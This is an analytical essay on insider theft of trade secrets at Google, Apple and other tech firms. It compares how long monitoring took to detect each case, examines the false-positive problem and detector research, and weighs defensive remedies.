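Google told Bloomberg that it had strengthened its safeguards and had alerted law enforcement immediately after discovering the incident, according to The Hacker News' *Three Former Google Engineers Indicted* (2026). The indictment doesn't say when Google alerted law enforcement. The FBI's search took place eight months after the interview.

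Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*. NDTV's *3 Iranian techies accused of being spies charged with stealing trade secrets* reported that all three defendants pleaded not guilty.

### Two departures from Apple

Apple acted quickly against Zhang partly because he told his supervisor that he was joining a competitor. When Di Liu, a design engineer who worked on the Vision Pro headset, resigned on 30 October 2024, he said he wanted to spend time with his family and look after his health. Apple (2025) alleges that Snap, which makes augmented-reality glasses, had offered him a job twelve days earlier.

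Apple says it would have cut off his access if he had told the truth. Instead, it let him work the standard two weeks' notice. On 12 November, three days before he left, he allegedly copied thousands of files to a personal cloud account. Thousands of the file names contained code names for secret projects, so a rule that flagged such names might have caught this transfer and Ding's.

Apple found the copying by examining Liu's work laptop. MacRumors' *Apple Accuses Former Employee of Stealing Vision Pro Secrets* (2025) reported that the logs showed he had picked out folders one by one and renamed some after moving them. Apple's complaint doesn't explain what prompted the examination or when it took place. It cites Liu's LinkedIn profile as evidence of his job at Snap, so someone at Apple may have seen the profile and become suspicious. Apple sued him for breach of contract on 24 June 2025.

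#### Chang Liu's access after he left

In the second case, the employee allegedly took the files after he had left. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who worked on the iPhone, moved to OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple (2026) alleges that he kept a work laptop and ignored requests to attend an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices. On about 9 February he found that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He wrote "LOL" to Yu-Ting Peng, a colleague still at Apple, and said it was "so funny". Over several weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files.

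An alert for downloads by former employees should produce very few false positives. Apple may not have had one, or the bug may have made Liu look like a current employee. After discovering the problem, Apple checked its server logs for the few other users affected by the bug and found no sign that they had taken anything.

PPC Land's *OpenAI hires 400 ex-Apple staff now Apple sues over stolen secrets* says Apple's investigation began after Liu left and failed to respond. That is plausible, but Apple describes his silence without claiming that it prompted the investigation. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reported that Apple found the bug while investigating his messages with a colleague. In both accounts, Apple was investigating Liu before it knew about the downloads.

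Apple was already investigating in February, when it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns. If Liu's downloads lasted several weeks from the 9th, some probably took place after the investigation began. Apple says it ended his access as soon as it learned of the breach, but does not say when it learned of it. It sued Liu, OpenAI and OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, on 10 July.

Apple also alleges that people at OpenAI helped new recruits get past Apple's exit checks. The company says Tan warned recruits not to reveal where they were going, so that they could stay at Apple as long as possible, and that he and his colleagues shared an internal Apple document on security procedures for departing staff. Liu allegedly coached Peng on how to copy files without getting into "trouble with the security team". If this is true, Apple can't rely on future departing employees to give themselves away as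 Zhang did.

Apple later obtained the MacBook that Liu had used after leaving. According to Daring Fireball's *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu’s MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), Apple says the laptop showed that he had used an Apple circuit schematic in his work at OpenAI and, once he knew about the investigation, had sent a colleague instructions for destroying evidence. OpenAI denies the allegations, and Apple has not proved them in court (Gear Live, 2026).

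### Has detection become faster?

The kind of theft may explain more of the difference in delays than the year does. The two shortest delays, at Intel and xAI in 2025, don't necessarily show that companies have improved, because Luo and Li were leaving and copied their files within a few days. Apple caught Zhang, who also copied files in a rush before leaving, within days in 2018. Google's long delays involved people who uploaded files over many months while they stayed in their jobs.

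Recent cases also look quick because any thefts from 2025 that take a long time to find are mostly still missing from the record, while some that were found quickly are already in it. A theft that began in July 2025 can't have a known delay of 23 months until June 2027. Court cases can add to the wait before a theft becomes public. The Ghandali indictment came four and a half years after the first alleged upload, and on the same timetable a theft from July 2025 would become public in about January 2030.

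Google's cases are slightly better evidence of improvement, because they show the same company at different times. Google missed uploads by both Samaneh Ghandali and Ding in 2021 and 2022, but in the second half of 2023 it noticed new uploads by each of them, within about two weeks for Ghandali and six days for Ding. Perhaps it had added better rules by then. But two cases are too few to be sure, and Google's systems had already caught Soroor's USB copying in June 2022.

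### Thefts that never reach court

Every case here became public because someone discovered the theft and then sued or prosecuted. Undiscovered thefts have no measured delay, and including them would make companies look slower to find them.

While investigating Chang Liu, Apple says, it found that other employees had emailed confidential information to their personal accounts before leaving for OpenAI. In August 2026 Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. If the allegations are true, Apple might never have discovered what some of these people did if it had not been investigating Liu. The investigation was also mostly limited to evidence on Apple's own devices and systems.

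Other cases missing from the public record would make companies look better. If Luo had given up after Intel blocked his hard drive, Intel would have had no stolen files to sue over, and few people outside the company would have heard of the block. A company that catches someone early and gets its files back also has little reason to go to court, where it would have to reveal the leak and let the other side's lawyers examine its security. xAI wrote that it held off suing while Li appeared to cooperate, so the 17-day detection might have stayed private if he had remembered his password.

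Google's use of affidavits suggests that it also had cases that were never disclosed. The public knows about Soroor Ghandali's USB drive and Ding's 66 files only because prosecutors later brought charges over other copying. Google may have settled many more incidents with a signed affidavit, and some of those affidavits may have been truthful.

These omissions bias the evidence in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies can tell which has the larger effect. Outsiders therefore can't use the court cases to estimate what share of thefts monitoring catches, or how long a typical theft goes unnoticed. Companies could get better estimates by searching the old logs of randomly chosen employees for transfers that raised no alert, though this would still miss photographs of screens.

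## The three timelines side by side

The public records on Levandowski, Zhang and Ding are much fuller than those on the later cases and give exact dates for most steps in each theft. The table lists these dates and the number of days between them.

| | Levandowski (Google) | Zhang (Apple) | Ding (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First taking | 11 December 2015 | 28 April 2018 (data only) | 21 May 2022 |
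| Volume | About 14,000 files, 9.7 GB | A folder of about 40 GB, two circuit boards and a server | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages |
| Method | Download to work laptop, then copy to a portable device | Download, then AirDrop to his wife's laptop | Paste into notes, then upload as PDFs to a personal account |
| Resignation | 27 January 2016 | 30 April 2018 | 26 December 2023 |
| Trigger | Colleagues leaving for Otto | His new job and evasive answers | An upload of 66 files, then an outside tip |
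| First review of past activity | By 5 October 2016 | 1 May 2018 | 29 December 2023 |
| Confrontation | No interview known; arbitration from October 2016 | 2 May 2018 | 8 December 2023, about the 66 files |
| First public legal action | Lawsuit, 23 February 2017 | Criminal complaint, 9 July 2018 | Indictment, 5 March 2024 |
| **Days from first taking to discovery** | **299** | **3** | **587** |
| Days from first taking to resignation | 47 | 2 | 584 |
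| Days from resignation to discovery | 252 | 1 | 3 |
| Days from discovery to legal action | 141 | 69 | 67 |

The 299-day figure for Levandowski is probably slightly too long. It ends on the date of an email in which a lawyer was already asking about the download, so somebody must have found it slightly earlier. The count would be between 340 and 370 days if it started with the Google Drive downloads that the US Department of Justice dates from about October 2015.

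Apple's three days cover only the data. By Zhang's account, the hardware had already been missing for at least a month.

The date of Ding's first upload is firm, but the date Google discovered the theft is debatable. Ding made an upload that Google noticed on 2 December 2023, 560 days after the first, but 587 days is the better figure for how long the theft as a whole went undiscovered.

### Why Google looks both slow and quick

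Google took almost 200 times as long to discover Ding's theft as Apple took to discover Zhang's, counting from when each man first took material. Counting from their resignations, Google took three days and Apple took one. The gap nearly disappears because the second count excludes the 584 days Ding kept working at Google after his first upload. Levandowski left only 47 days after his main download, so in his case Google looks slow on both counts.

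The three-day figure probably makes Google look better than it should. Zhang's resignation led directly to Apple's review, but nothing public shows that Ding's resignation led to Google's. Google searched his history because of a tip that happened to arrive two days after he resigned. If he had waited until February to resign, the same tip would have led Google to the theft before his resignation, and the measured delay would have been negative.

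Another way to judge the investigators is to measure the delay from the event that prompted the full review. Apple's staff began reviewing the day after the resignation meeting, and Google's began within about a day of the tip. In Levandowski's case, roughly ten weeks passed between his colleagues' departures in late July and the lawyer's email. This measure is also flawed in Ding's case, because Google already had a reason to look at his history when it questioned him on 8 December, 21 days before it did so.

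### Preventing loss and recovering files

For preventing loss, the time from when an employee first takes files to when the company finds out matters most, because an employee who still has access can keep taking them. How quickly the company has to act depends on how the employee takes the files.

Levandowski downloaded the 14,000 files to his work laptop on a Friday and attached the portable device the following Monday, so Google had one weekend to act while the files were still on a machine it managed. Zhang left less time, making his main downloads on a Saturday and the first AirDrop transfer that Sunday. Apple responded very quickly by the standards of these cases, but too late to stop the copying. Only an automatic block, or a person responding to an alert over the weekend, could have stopped it.

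Ding's first uploads went straight to his personal account, so Google had no time to stop those files before they left the company. But he took most of the documents later. On the first day, he uploaded 129 of the 1,255 documents that prosecutors counted, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. If Google had found the first batch within three days and cut off his access, it would have prevented the theft of about 90% of the documents.

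The Wire China reported that Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents by the end of July 2022, including 55 of the 105 that prosecutors called trade secrets. Even if Google had taken three months to discover the theft, it could still have protected more than half of the documents and the other 50 alleged secrets. Earlier detection would therefore have helped far more against Ding than against the other two, who took most of their files within days.

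The number of days since resignation is more useful for judging the chance of recovering files. A departing employee may destroy copies or take them to a new employer or another country, and the former employer has less power to make them cooperate. Apple had the laptop belonging to Zhang's wife two days after he resigned. Google collected Ding's work devices nine days after he resigned, and the FBI obtained a warrant for the contents of his personal accounts on the eighteenth day.

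Google did much worse with Levandowski. Forty-four days after he resigned, he told Uber executives about the five disks, which he says he later had shredded. So Google might have recovered the disks for at least six weeks after he left. In May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had not returned the 14,000 files and probably still had them. The court had not yet seen the forensic report that described the shredding.

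Finding a theft soon after a resignation doesn't guarantee that the company will recover its files. Ding had already copied the files to his own computer when he resigned, and Apple depended on Zhang's willingness to fetch the laptop. Measuring the delay from resignation also doesn't work for someone who never resigns, such as Samaneh Ghandali.

### From discovery to legal action

Prosecutors charged Zhang 69 days after Apple reviewed his activity and charged Ding 67 days after Google found his earlier uploads. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the detection delays were very different. Agents arrested Zhang because he was about to fly to China, and prosecutors filed the complaint two days later, so his travel plans probably affected the date.

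The companies controlled only part of this period. Google referred Ding to the FBI seven days after discovering the uploads, and the remaining 60 days depended on investigators and prosecutors. It is not known how much of the period Apple controlled.

Waymo's 141 days are not directly comparable because they end with the company's own lawsuit, and it had already begun private arbitration against Levandowski. The misdirected supplier email arrived 69 days after the lawyer's email about the server, and Waymo sued 72 days later. Mistaking the supplier's email for the discovery would put Google's detection delay at 368 days instead of 299.

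Criminal charges against Levandowski took much longer. The grand jury indicted him 1,044 days after the lawyer's email and more than three and a half years after the main download.

Waiting to go to court does less damage if the company has already secured the files. Apple had the laptop and the hardware before the FBI searched Zhang's home, so the weeks that followed probably added little to its loss. Waymo had recovered nothing from Levandowski when it sued, and he was running Uber's self-driving programme throughout the 141 days.

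Slow detection did not prevent a conviction in any of the three cases. Levandowski was ordered to pay the most restitution, $756,499, and was fined $95,000, according to the US Department of Justice. Zhang was ordered to pay $146,984 in restitution and Ding nearly $190,000, so the amounts don't correspond to the length of the delay in detection.

### What software did and what people did

Company software recorded the data being taken in all three cases. As far as the public record shows, it blocked none of the transfers and probably raised a useful alert only once, over Ding's 66 files.

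Even that alert is inferred, because the Department of Justice wrote only that Google "detected this activity", which could mean an automatic alert or a check by an analyst. An alert seems much more likely, since an analyst would have had little chance of finding 66 files unaided among millions of daily transfers. But the detection led only to the interview on 8 December, not to a search of Ding's history.

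In all three cases, people prompted the full review. At Waymo they were managers worried about departures, at Apple a suspicious supervisor, and in Ding's case someone outside Google.

The Next Web wrote that Google "detected the exfiltration", which is true of the 66 files but misleading about the thousand or so earlier ones.

Still, in each case the logs turned a vague suspicion into a list of files and dates. The tip showed that Ding had an undeclared company, which he could have been fired for but which didn't prove that he had taken anything. Zhang's supervisor had only a bad impression of a conversation. Google's managers knew that Levandowski's former colleagues were joining him, which was not evidence of theft.

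So monitoring deserves most of the credit for establishing what the three men took. It also deserves some credit for revealing that something was wrong in Ding's case, but none that outsiders can see in the other two.

The timing of the log reviews also mattered. Apple's staff read Zhang's records before they questioned him, so they could contradict his denials. Google questioned Ding before checking the logs for earlier uploads, so its investigator had no list of them to ask him about.

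### Why three cases cannot show a trend

In order of discovery, the delays were 299 days in 2016, three days in 2018 and 587 days in 2023. They do not steadily rise or fall. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence of a trend, because three unrelated numbers are in rising or falling order one time in three by chance.

Comparing only Google's two cases doesn't show whether the company became much better or much worse at detecting theft. Between Levandowski's case and Ding's, its delay measured from the first taking almost doubled, from 299 days to 587, but its delay measured from resignation fell from 252 days to three.

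Detecting Levandowski's quick bulk download also required different abilities from detecting Ding's slow, disguised uploads. Google might have caught a download like Levandowski's immediately in 2022, and it might have missed uploads like Ding's just as badly in 2015.

Only one of the three cases involves Apple, so its speed in detecting Zhang's theft can't show how quickly it usually finds one. Di Liu allegedly copied files before leaving Apple for Snap in 2024, and Apple could have taken up to 224 days to detect it.

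## Why recorded activity went so long without a response

Apple and Google logged much of the copying as it happened, so a lack of records can't explain Google's long delays. Other possible explanations include the employees' legitimate access and a shortage of people to read the logs. Most of these explain one of the three thefts well but are a poor fit for the others.

### Permission made theft look like work

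All three men had permission to open the files they took, so a rule that flagged unauthorized access would not have triggered an alert for any of them.

This seems typical of insider theft. Cappelli, who studied the subject at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, told Silicon UK that technical staff "steal what they work on", usually with authorised access and during normal working hours.

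Google has had a more sophisticated detector since 2018, but it has the same weakness. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system compares the people who have previously opened a document with the people the employee works with, judging by shared meetings, code reviews and managers. If the two groups have little in common, the access gets a high score. An engineer who opens documents that close colleagues also read gets a low score. The paper calls the system "unsuitable for detecting a rogue employee's access to sensitive files" that relate directly to the employee's work, and says Google has other defences against this.

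Facade was therefore in use throughout Ding's uploads, but it probably gave many of his documents low scores because they concerned the infrastructure he worked on. Google's data-loss prevention system was presumably one of the other defences, and Ding had found a way around part of it.

Permission to read a file doesn't include moving it to a personal account or a family laptop. Legitimate access explains why nobody reacted when the three men opened the files, but not why nobody reacted to what they did next. It also can't explain why Google was slower than Apple, since Zhang, at Apple, had legitimate access too.

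### Routine copying, unranked files and a senior engineer

One explanation applies mainly to Levandowski. Sasha Zbrozek, who designed the server, said that hardware engineers all downloaded the whole repository. If 100 engineers did so once a year, perhaps when they got a new laptop, a rule that flagged downloads of 14,000 files would fire about twice a week and almost always be wrong. This is a good explanation for why the size of the download didn't stand out, but it doesn't explain the lack of response to the storage device or the reformatted laptop. It also doesn't fit Zhang, whose bulk searches were far from routine for him.

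Google may also not have ranked the files as especially sensitive. Zbrozek had called them low-value, and his colleague Pierre-Yves Droz admitted at the trial that he had put an old LiDAR from work into an artwork at the Burning Man festival, Courthouse News reported. An old device reveals less than current circuit designs, but the story suggests a fairly relaxed attitude to the hardware. If a company hasn't decided which files matter most, its monitoring software can't pick them out by label, and its analysts have no reason to check one server before another.

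Clear labels are not enough, though. The drawing that led to Zhang's conviction carried a notice forbidding copying, and no public evidence shows that the notice triggered an alert.

Levandowski's seniority may also have lowered suspicion. Fortune (2017) reports that Judge Alsup called him Waymo's "former star engineer", and Zbrozek's innocent explanations for the download depended on Levandowski being a senior manager. But his position should also have made the download look odd, because a manager has less need for a full set of circuit designs than the engineers who edit them. Seniority can't explain Google's longest delay, since Ding was not a senior manager.

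### Disguised and gradual uploads

Ding copied and pasted text in a way that removed signs of where it came from. This is the best explanation for why rules about the content of files missed his uploads, and it could account for most of the 587 days. But it did not disguise where the files were going, and a rule that flagged documents sent to personal accounts would not have depended on who wrote them.

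Ding is less likely to have stayed below a volume limit, because he uploaded in bursts. A limit of 100 documents a day would have flagged him on the first day. Google may have had no such limit, or a higher one to avoid flagging employees backing up personal files. Small uploads better explain why the alleged thefts by Samaneh Ghandali, who averaged about three files a week, went so long without a response.

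### Too few readers and too much trust

Zbrozek knew of nobody who monitored downloads from Waymo's design server. Apple's database team also seems to have read Zhang's records only when New Product Security asked it to. Apple responded faster because of that request, not because staff were watching the database all weekend.

By the time of Ding's uploads, Google had analysts assigned to this work, but they may have had too much to read. Kantchelian and colleagues designed Facade to work with ten audits a day at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Over 250 working days a year, that is 2,500 audits, or one for every 40 employees. Google may have enough analysts to do more, but the target gives some idea of how selective they have to be.

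Google's clearest mistake was accepting Ding's word in December 2023, but that accounts for only 21 of the 587 days. The same mistake may have done more harm in the Ghandali case. Google accepted a signed assurance from Soroor Ghandali in June 2022, and her sister allegedly continued uploading files for another 13 months.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Almost all alerts are false, which gives companies a reasonable excuse for ignoring many of them. About 2,700 people had access to the confidential databases for Apple's car project. If a monitoring rule wrongly flagged each person on an average of one working day in 1,000, it would produce about 675 false alerts over 250 working days.

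If there were one thief that year and the rule flagged them once, only one of the 676 alerts would be real, so an analyst could close every alert unread and be right more than 99.8% of the time.

Still, 675 alerts a year is fewer than three a day. At half an hour each, they would take one analyst about two months to review. Apple could easily afford that to protect a secret project.

False positives become unmanageable when a company has many rules and many employees. If a company had 100,000 employees and 20 rules, and each rule wrongly flagged one employee in 1,000 every working day, analysts would face 2,000 false positives a day. At half an hour each, the company would need 125 people working eight-hour days to read them.

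Checking individual events makes the problem worse, because each employee produces many events a day. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company that logs 10 million events a day. A rule that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would generate 10,000 false alerts a day, and they expect analysts would soon ignore the alerts.

#### When the excuse fails

A company that gets too many false positives can raise its alert threshold, though it will then miss more of the subtle thefts. Zhang's activity in one database rose to about 300 times his earlier daily average, so even a threshold of 100 times that average would have flagged it.

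Nobody has published how often innocent engineers at Apple reach 100 times their average. If it happened on one person-day in 100,000, the 2,700 employees would produce about seven false alarms a year.

The ratio would need to be combined with a minimum number of log entries, because somebody who normally opens one document a month could exceed 100 times their daily average by opening four in a day. A minimum of 1,000 entries would exclude such cases and still catch Zhang, who generated 3,390 over two days.

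A higher threshold would not have caught Levandowski, because his download was the same size as everyone else's. Google would have had to look for several events in combination. Suppose one employee in 100 innocently used the server for the first time in a given fortnight, one in 100 attached a storage device and one in 100 reformatted a laptop. If these events were independent, only one employee in a million would innocently do all three in that fortnight.

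In practice the three events are not independent. An engineer who gets a new laptop may download the designs, copy some old files to a portable drive and wipe the old machine, all in the same week. A rule that flags the combination would therefore produce more false positives than the multiplication gives, but far fewer than a rule that flags any one of the events.

The volume of file transfers best excuses Google's failure to respond to Ding's early uploads. With six million uploads and downloads a day, even a rule that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 would produce 60 false alarms daily. By 8 December 2023, though, Google only had to search one person's history, so the volume does not excuse its stopping at 66 files.

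### What CERT found about departing employees

Companies can reduce false positives by looking hardest at people who are about to leave. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) tested how far back a company would need to look. The researchers worked at CERT, which had collected hundreds of cases of insider crime from American court records and news reports.

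In 48 cases of intellectual-property theft, more than half of the thieves had taken something within 30 days of leaving. For a more precise estimate, Moore and colleagues counted the days between the last known theft and the employee's departure in 26 cases. They had started with 93 cases, then excluded 45 that didn't have the right sequence of events and 22 without exact dates.

They then fitted a curve in which each day further back is about 2% less likely to be the day of the last theft, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of cases. On average, reviewing the final 60 days would catch about 70% of the last thefts, while reviewing only the final three weeks would catch slightly more than 30%. Looking back more than about 130 days added very little.

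The evidence for these percentages is fairly weak. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that the curve differed significantly from the 26 real cases, although it was the best fit of those they tried. They also included only employees who had left before anyone discovered the theft. Of the three engineers, only Levandowski would have qualified, because Zhang and Ding were still formally employed when their companies found the copying.

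More importantly, the study measured the last theft rather than the first. Ding uploaded his final 66 files 34 days before his planned last day, so a 60-day review would count as a success by this measure. But that review would have found only files Google already knew about, because the earlier uploads had ended 248 days before his last day.

### How well detectors perform in tests

The detection system Facade has had one of the more realistic tests. Google asked 15 employees to spend two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal work, such as designs for the next hardware product or unpublished AI research. Their activity was mixed in with everyone else's at the company. When analysts could audit ten people a day, the system flagged three or four of the 15 for them to review.

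That is impressive for such a large company, but most of the attackers still escaped detection. The test was also easier than Ding's case in two ways. The volunteers looked for information outside their own jobs, which is what Facade is designed to detect. And Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that an analyst who audited an attacker would recognise the attack, whereas a Google investigator interviewed Ding and closed the case. The volunteers were not allowed to remove any data, so the test doesn't show how well Google detects exfiltration.

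#### Invented employees

*Chimera* (2025) notes that companies rarely share real logs and that labelling them is expensive. Most researchers therefore use artificial data from CERT, which simulates the logins, emails, file use and web browsing of an invented company. Version r4.2 has 1,000 employees and about 33 million activities over 18 months. Experts planted malicious activity for 70 of the employees, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025).

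In the CERT company, 7% of the workforce are malicious insiders, compared with 0.04% if there is one thief among Apple's 2,700 database users. The higher share makes alerts look much more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches every thief and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. It would flag 70 thieves and about nine innocent employees in the CERT company, but one thief and 27 innocent people among Apple's 2,700 users.

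Some tests reduce the harmless activity even further. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify logs and reported a false-positive rate of 2.2% on r4.2. The test used fewer than 20,000 harmless samples, while the full dataset has about 60,000 activities a day. If each sample was one activity and the error rate stayed the same, the system would produce about 1,300 false positives a day at a company of only 1,000 people.

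Li and colleagues also used their system at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, where they estimated from past logs that it could cut manual review by about 90%. They gave no figure for the thefts it would miss. Without one, the estimate doesn't show whether the system can detect thefts, because discarding every log would also eliminate manual review.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reduced false positives on the CERT r4.2 data from about 80 a day to six by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alert. The paper wrongly describes the data as coming from a real company. Even if a real company had the same rate, six false positives a day for 1,000 employees would mean more than 600 a day for 100,000.

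Artificial data also can't show how unusual innocent behavior can be. A real engineer might download an entire repository because of a new laptop, or open hundreds of documents before a deadline. CERT generated the harmless activity at random from fixed probabilities, and Kantchelian and colleagues found real employees much less predictable, so tests on this data probably underestimate false positives. Glasser and Lindauer, who described the CERT data in 2013, warned that results on it do not directly indicate how a detector would perform at a company, and *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) repeats that warning.

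The thefts planted in the CERT data are also limited. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), none involves gathering and preparing files in several stages before removing them. Ding prepared his files in stages, so a detector could score perfectly on the CERT data without being tested on a method like his.

#### From artificial data to real logs

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested detectors on artificial and real data. The real data included login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contained a planned attack by security testers. His detectors found almost nothing in these records when he allowed ten false positives a day. The records were an especially hard test because they came from a single type of log and had no information about people's jobs or devices.

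Canale also simulated a company with 200 employees, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. Rules based on known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When he limited false positives to 100 a day, the rules found only 1% of the attacks. Combining weak signals about linked people, devices and services found 65% with no more than one false positive a day. But when the simulated company was ten times larger, the share of attacks that analysts could find with ten false positives a day fell by half.

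His detectors initially missed bulk theft that showed up only as high volume in one log. After he added a baseline for each person, table and hour, they found 29 of 39 such cases. This supports the idea that simply comparing Zhang's activity with his past activity could have exposed him, although the simulated employees were more uniform than real ones.

### Which remedies would have exposed the thefts

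No single remedy would have exposed all three thefts on the first day. The table gives the earliest date each remedy could have exposed a theft, assuming someone followed up on the result.

| Remedy | Levandowski | Zhang | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing leavers' past activity | 27 January 2016, if the review covered at least 47 days | 30 April 2018 | 26 December 2023, if the review covered at least 238 days |
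| Limiting bulk access | 11 December 2015 | 28 April 2018 | Unlikely to expose him |
| Alerts on first-time access | 11 December 2015 | 28 April 2018, if the rule covered types of document | Unlikely to expose him |
| Controlling personal cloud accounts | Would not cover the main download | Would not cover AirDrop | 21 May 2022 |
| Joining personnel and travel information to logs | 27 January 2016 | 28 April 2018 | Possibly 29 October 2022 |

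#### Reviewing leavers' past activity

Reviewing every departing employee's activity is the only one of these remedies that could have exposed all three men without a well-chosen alert. It would have helped most with Levandowski, whose downloads Google could have found on the day he resigned instead of 252 days later. When he resigned, he had already copied the files, but he still had the disks he later said he destroyed.

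A review of a departing employee's activity can miss a theft if it doesn't go back far enough. Cappelli advised companies to look back 30 days when someone resigns. For Levandowski, that would have covered the six documents he exported in January but missed the 14,000 files by more than two weeks. A 60-day review would have covered both. Moore and colleagues saw little benefit in looking back more than 130 days, but even that would have been too short for Ding.

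A company could review 60 days of activity first, then search the full record if it found anything suspicious. This would keep most reviews short, and Google would have found Ding's uploads this way if it had treated his 66 files as suspicious.

If a tenth of Apple's 2,700 database users left each year and each review took two hours, the reviews would take about a third of one analyst's time. Under the same assumptions, a company with 100,000 employees would need about a dozen full-time analysts. That is a lot of staff, but far fewer than it would need to read everyone's logs all year.

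The reviews would also intrude on many departing employees who had done nothing wrong. Moore and colleagues list loss of privacy, lower productivity and false accusations among the drawbacks, and recommend that companies get employees to agree to such reviews when they are hired. Reviewing all departing employees is fairer than relying on a supervisor's impression. It would also have covered Di Liu, who allegedly hid his new job from Apple.

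#### Limiting bulk access

A limit on how much an employee can download without approval would have interrupted Levandowski and Zhang on the first day of their main downloads. Either might have got around it, but only by giving a plausible excuse for approval or by taking fewer files at a time over a longer period. Ding copied from documents he could read one by one, so a limit high enough to allow normal work would probably not have stopped him.

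Treating downloads as suspicious mainly burdens honest engineers. Zbrozek complained of the investigation's "chilling effect", telling Waymo's lawyers he was uncomfortable that they were "trying to ascribe suspicion" to full downloads.

He was not a suspect, and the lawyers were asking about one former colleague. Limiting everyone's downloads could cause wider unease. Engineers might avoid taking files they needed, work from old copies, or waste time asking for permission. A circuit board mistake caused by an outdated drawing could easily cost more than an analyst's salary.

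But Zbrozek complained partly that lawyers had treated a normal practice as suspicious after the fact. If Google had announced a clear limit in advance, engineers would at least have known what the company considered unusual. Google could also have left full downloads unrestricted for the engineers who did them regularly and required only people like Levandowski, who had never used the server, to get approval.

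#### Alerts on first-time access

An alert when somebody first used the design server would have flagged Levandowski three days before he attached the storage device. But new employees and people who change teams also use systems for the first time, so most alerts would concern people in their first few weeks.

Facade avoids this by comparing employees with their colleagues instead of their own past, so a new engineer who opens the team's files looks normal. But Levandowski would probably have looked normal too, since the people he worked with used the server. To catch him, a company would have to accept more alerts about newcomers or exclude people who had recently joined or moved.

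Zhang had used both databases before, so he would have set off such an alert only if it distinguished between types of document, such as circuit designs and battery requirements. Ding's documents were closer to his job, but a similar rule for destinations might have flagged his first upload to a personal account. The 66 files he uploaded in December 2023 went to a different account from the earlier ones, so a rule like this may be how Google detected them, although nothing public confirms it.

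#### Controlling personal cloud accounts

Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts would have been the best defence against Ding. It could have stopped him on 21 May 2022, before any of the 1,255 documents left. Google would have needed to distinguish personal accounts from company ones, because it could not reasonably block its engineers from using its own cloud service.

It would have done much less against the others. Levandowski used a portable device and Zhang used AirDrop, so their employers would have needed to restrict those as well. Jinfeng Luo's case suggests that blocking only some routes isn't enough, since he allegedly switched to another device after Intel blocked the first. Even if a company blocks every route, an employee can still photograph the screen.

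Employees also have innocent reasons to use personal accounts at work, such as saving a payslip. Blocking all uploads to these accounts would annoy them, while an alert would require the company to look at what they were saving. To protect employees' privacy, Google chose not to collect data from personal accounts or general browsing for Facade. That limit is sensible for a system that scores everyone, but Google then has to rely on other tools to notice files going to a personal account. A less intrusive option would be a warning that asks employees to confirm an upload and give a reason. Ding would then have had to give a false reason in writing on the first day he uploaded files.

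#### Joining personnel and travel information to logs

Zhang would have been the easiest to catch this way, because he was on leave. If the database had received the leave records, it could have sent an alert on the Saturday, a day before he began moving files to his wife's laptop. The company would have needed someone on duty that weekend to read the alert.

Levandowski's personnel records would have contained little of use until he resigned, because Google didn't know about his meetings at Uber. His resignation could then have triggered a log review automatically, without a request from his manager.

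Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 until 25 March 2023. Google told employees to report remote work abroad, but the indictments don't mention whether he reported this trip. If Google had noticed the trip as soon as he arrived and checked his uploads, it could have found the theft 161 days after it began, when he had taken less than half of the documents he eventually took. But many employees were working from home in 2022, so his absence from the office would not have been a strong clue.

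This remedy requires more sensitive information than the others. A security analyst does not generally need to know who is on parental leave, let alone who is ill. The personnel department could reduce the intrusion by reporting to the monitoring system only that an employee should not be working that day.

Travel rules could also be unfair. An alert for every trip to China would mostly flag employees with family there, nearly all of them innocent, who would have good reason to feel that their employer distrusted them because of their origins. Google checks whether Facade flags certain groups of employees disproportionately, and a travel rule would need the same check. A fairer rule would flag contradictions regardless of country, such as a badge scan in California while the employee's laptop is connected from abroad.
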